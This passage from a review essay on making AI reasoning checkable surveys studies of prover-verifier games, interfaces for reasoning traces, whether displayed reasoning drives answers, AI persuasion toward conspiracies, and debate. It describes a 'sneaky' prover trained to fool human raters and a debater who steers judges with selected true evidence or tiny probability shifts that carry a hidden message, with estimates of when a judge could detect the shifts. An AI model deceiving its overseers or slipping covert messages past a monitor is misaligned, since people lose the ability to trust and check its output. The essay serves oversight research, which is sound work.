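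Raters also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The verifier could learn from each new trick, but the raters weren't trained to spot them. The method therefore produces an honest model that is easier to read and, as a by-product, a sneaky one that is better at deceiving people. A person who doesn't know whether a model is honest or sneaky needs the verifier's help as well as a clear solution.

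Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The helpful prover's accuracy rose about half as much as that of the model trained only for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues also used only one set of fairly easy problems, and training required the correct answers. It leaves open whether legibility would carry over to problems whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones where people most need legible solutions.

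Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax came from using the same text both to work out the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee separated these tasks by training a solver only for accuracy, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the final answer. A "sneaky" translator, which had access to the correct answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones.

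| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, though the comparison in the last row may be unfair. Kim and Lee note that their single model had no space for reasoning before it wrote its solution, which may have hurt its accuracy. They also didn't test the translations on people, so the only evidence that they are easier to check is that they look shorter and better organized.

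Separating the solver's job from the translator's also means that the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which it was 43% of the time. Only the verifier can catch these errors because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, the honest translator is then arguing for a wrong answer, just as the sneaky one does.

### Letting readers choose the steps

Another approach leaves the model's reasoning unchanged and makes it easier to explore. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers, which can run to thousands of words. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides the text into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the first answer, and summarizes each one. Readers see the summaries first and can click through to the original steps.

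Eighteen people used two versions of the interface and also read plain text. They understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort with either version than with plain text. The study measured understanding, workload and trust, but not whether readers caught more wrong answers, which is what matters for oversight.

Readers can understand a strategy and still miss the faulty step in it. Those who open only some of the steps have to choose them from the summaries, and a summary can discourage readers from looking further. In the paper's example, about saving for a $100 wallet, Gemini writes that the model "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". The answer is right, but if it had been wrong, that sentence would have given readers a good reason to skip the steps where the mistake was.

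### Plausible, faithful and checkable

An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing to the reader. It is faithful if it describes how the model produced the answer. It is checkable if the reader can use it to find out whether the answer is right. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Explanation | Plausible | Faithful | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid maze route, drawn after a lucky guess | Yes | No | Yes |
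| All the numerical weights of a large linear model | No | Yes | No |
| Praise highlighted in a film review that ends badly | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can check it. People often find an answer by intuition and work out the justification afterwards, and that doesn't make a good justification any worse. Zhang and colleagues call the same idea "verifiability without transparency", meaning that a user can have good grounds for accepting a claim without knowing anything about the model's inner workings.

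This is fortunate, because the reasoning that models display often seems to have little effect on their answers. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Averaged over several kinds of task, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point in only 32% of cases. After its last change, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens.

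Later reasoning may be useful even when it doesn't change the answer, since a model might settle on an answer early and then check it. Stopping the reasoning early saved about 500 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 2%. Still, a late step that a reader chose to study would often come after the model had settled on its answer.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably prevent this. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever reasoning the models write first. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two things.

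The first was causal importance, or how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after every token and recorded *p*ₖ, the probability that the model would give its eventual answer after *k* tokens. Causal importance is the average distance between *p*ₖ and *p*_T, where *T* is the total number of tokens, using a standard distance between probability distributions. The score is near zero if the answer is already settled before the reasoning starts.

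To test sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times. This test is lenient because reasoning can pass it with steps missing.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and sufficiency fell on 17. On some puzzles about rearranging matrices, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results to check. Where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. Both scores rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, presumably because the model needed the reasoning to solve them.

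The problem seems fixable, at least in small models. Showing the model some good examples of reasoning before the main training raised both scores. Adding the scores to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy.

An explanation can include steps that played no part in producing the answer, and whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If a model guesses an answer and then writes a valid proof of it, the proof still shows that the answer is correct. But suppose a bank wants to know whether a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's neighborhood. The model could list five true and sensible financial reasons, and the bank could confirm all five without learning whether the neighborhood was the real reason. A developer looking for the cause of an error, or trying to predict how a model will behave in other cases, also needs to know which steps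 produced the answer.

A mistake in an explanation is a good reason to doubt the answer if the answer depended on the mistaken step, but not if the model wrote that step after reaching the answer.

### Steering with true statements

Readers who can check an explanation have some protection against lies, and people seem to need it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. People rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the ones that debunked them. As the title suggests, requiring a model to tell the truth limits its ability to promote conspiracies.

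Checking that an explanation is true doesn't remove a model's influence over what the reader comes to believe, because the model can usually choose among many true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who wins honestly but chooses statements that also convey something else. In the paper's example, the debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. The debater could prove this in several ways, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody had asked about or checked.

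The choice between equally correct answers can carry a message. Suppose a list contains 40 correct entries, 30 of them in one half, and a model has to name any one of the 40. If it picks at random, its answer will come from the half with more correct entries three times in four, so the answer is also evidence about which half that is. A model could also send a different message by favoring one half, without ever giving a wrong answer.

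Holland and colleagues analyze mathematically how Alice could send a one-bit message in doubly-efficient debate, where she states a probability for each step and the judge has to tolerate small errors. She shifts every probability up slightly for "yes" or down slightly for "no". For a task with *K* = 1, shifts below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, hardly affect her chance of winning. The amount she reveals grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. Ignoring constant factors, she would need about 2,400², or 5.8 million, steps to convey the message clearly with a shift of that size.

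That is a very long debate, and the calculation assumes that the judge has the whole transcript. A judge who reads only one disputed step would pick up almost nothing. But Holland and colleagues point out that organizations may keep transcripts for audits or reuse them, and later readers would see much more.

A partial remedy is to let Bob object to a persistent drift as well as to a single bad number. The judge then averages Alice's errors over a window of recent steps, where honest errors mostly cancel out but deliberate shifts add up. A window of 256 steps can catch a shift of 1/2,400. Halving the shift quadruples the window needed, and a longer window means more work for the judge. With this rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her numbers by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time.

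This catches only debaters who shift probabilities. In the bridge example, the debater doesn't have to shift any, because each piece of evidence about maintenance can be exactly right. The opponent could mention other causes of the damage, but they have no incentive to, since the bridge is unsafe whatever caused it.
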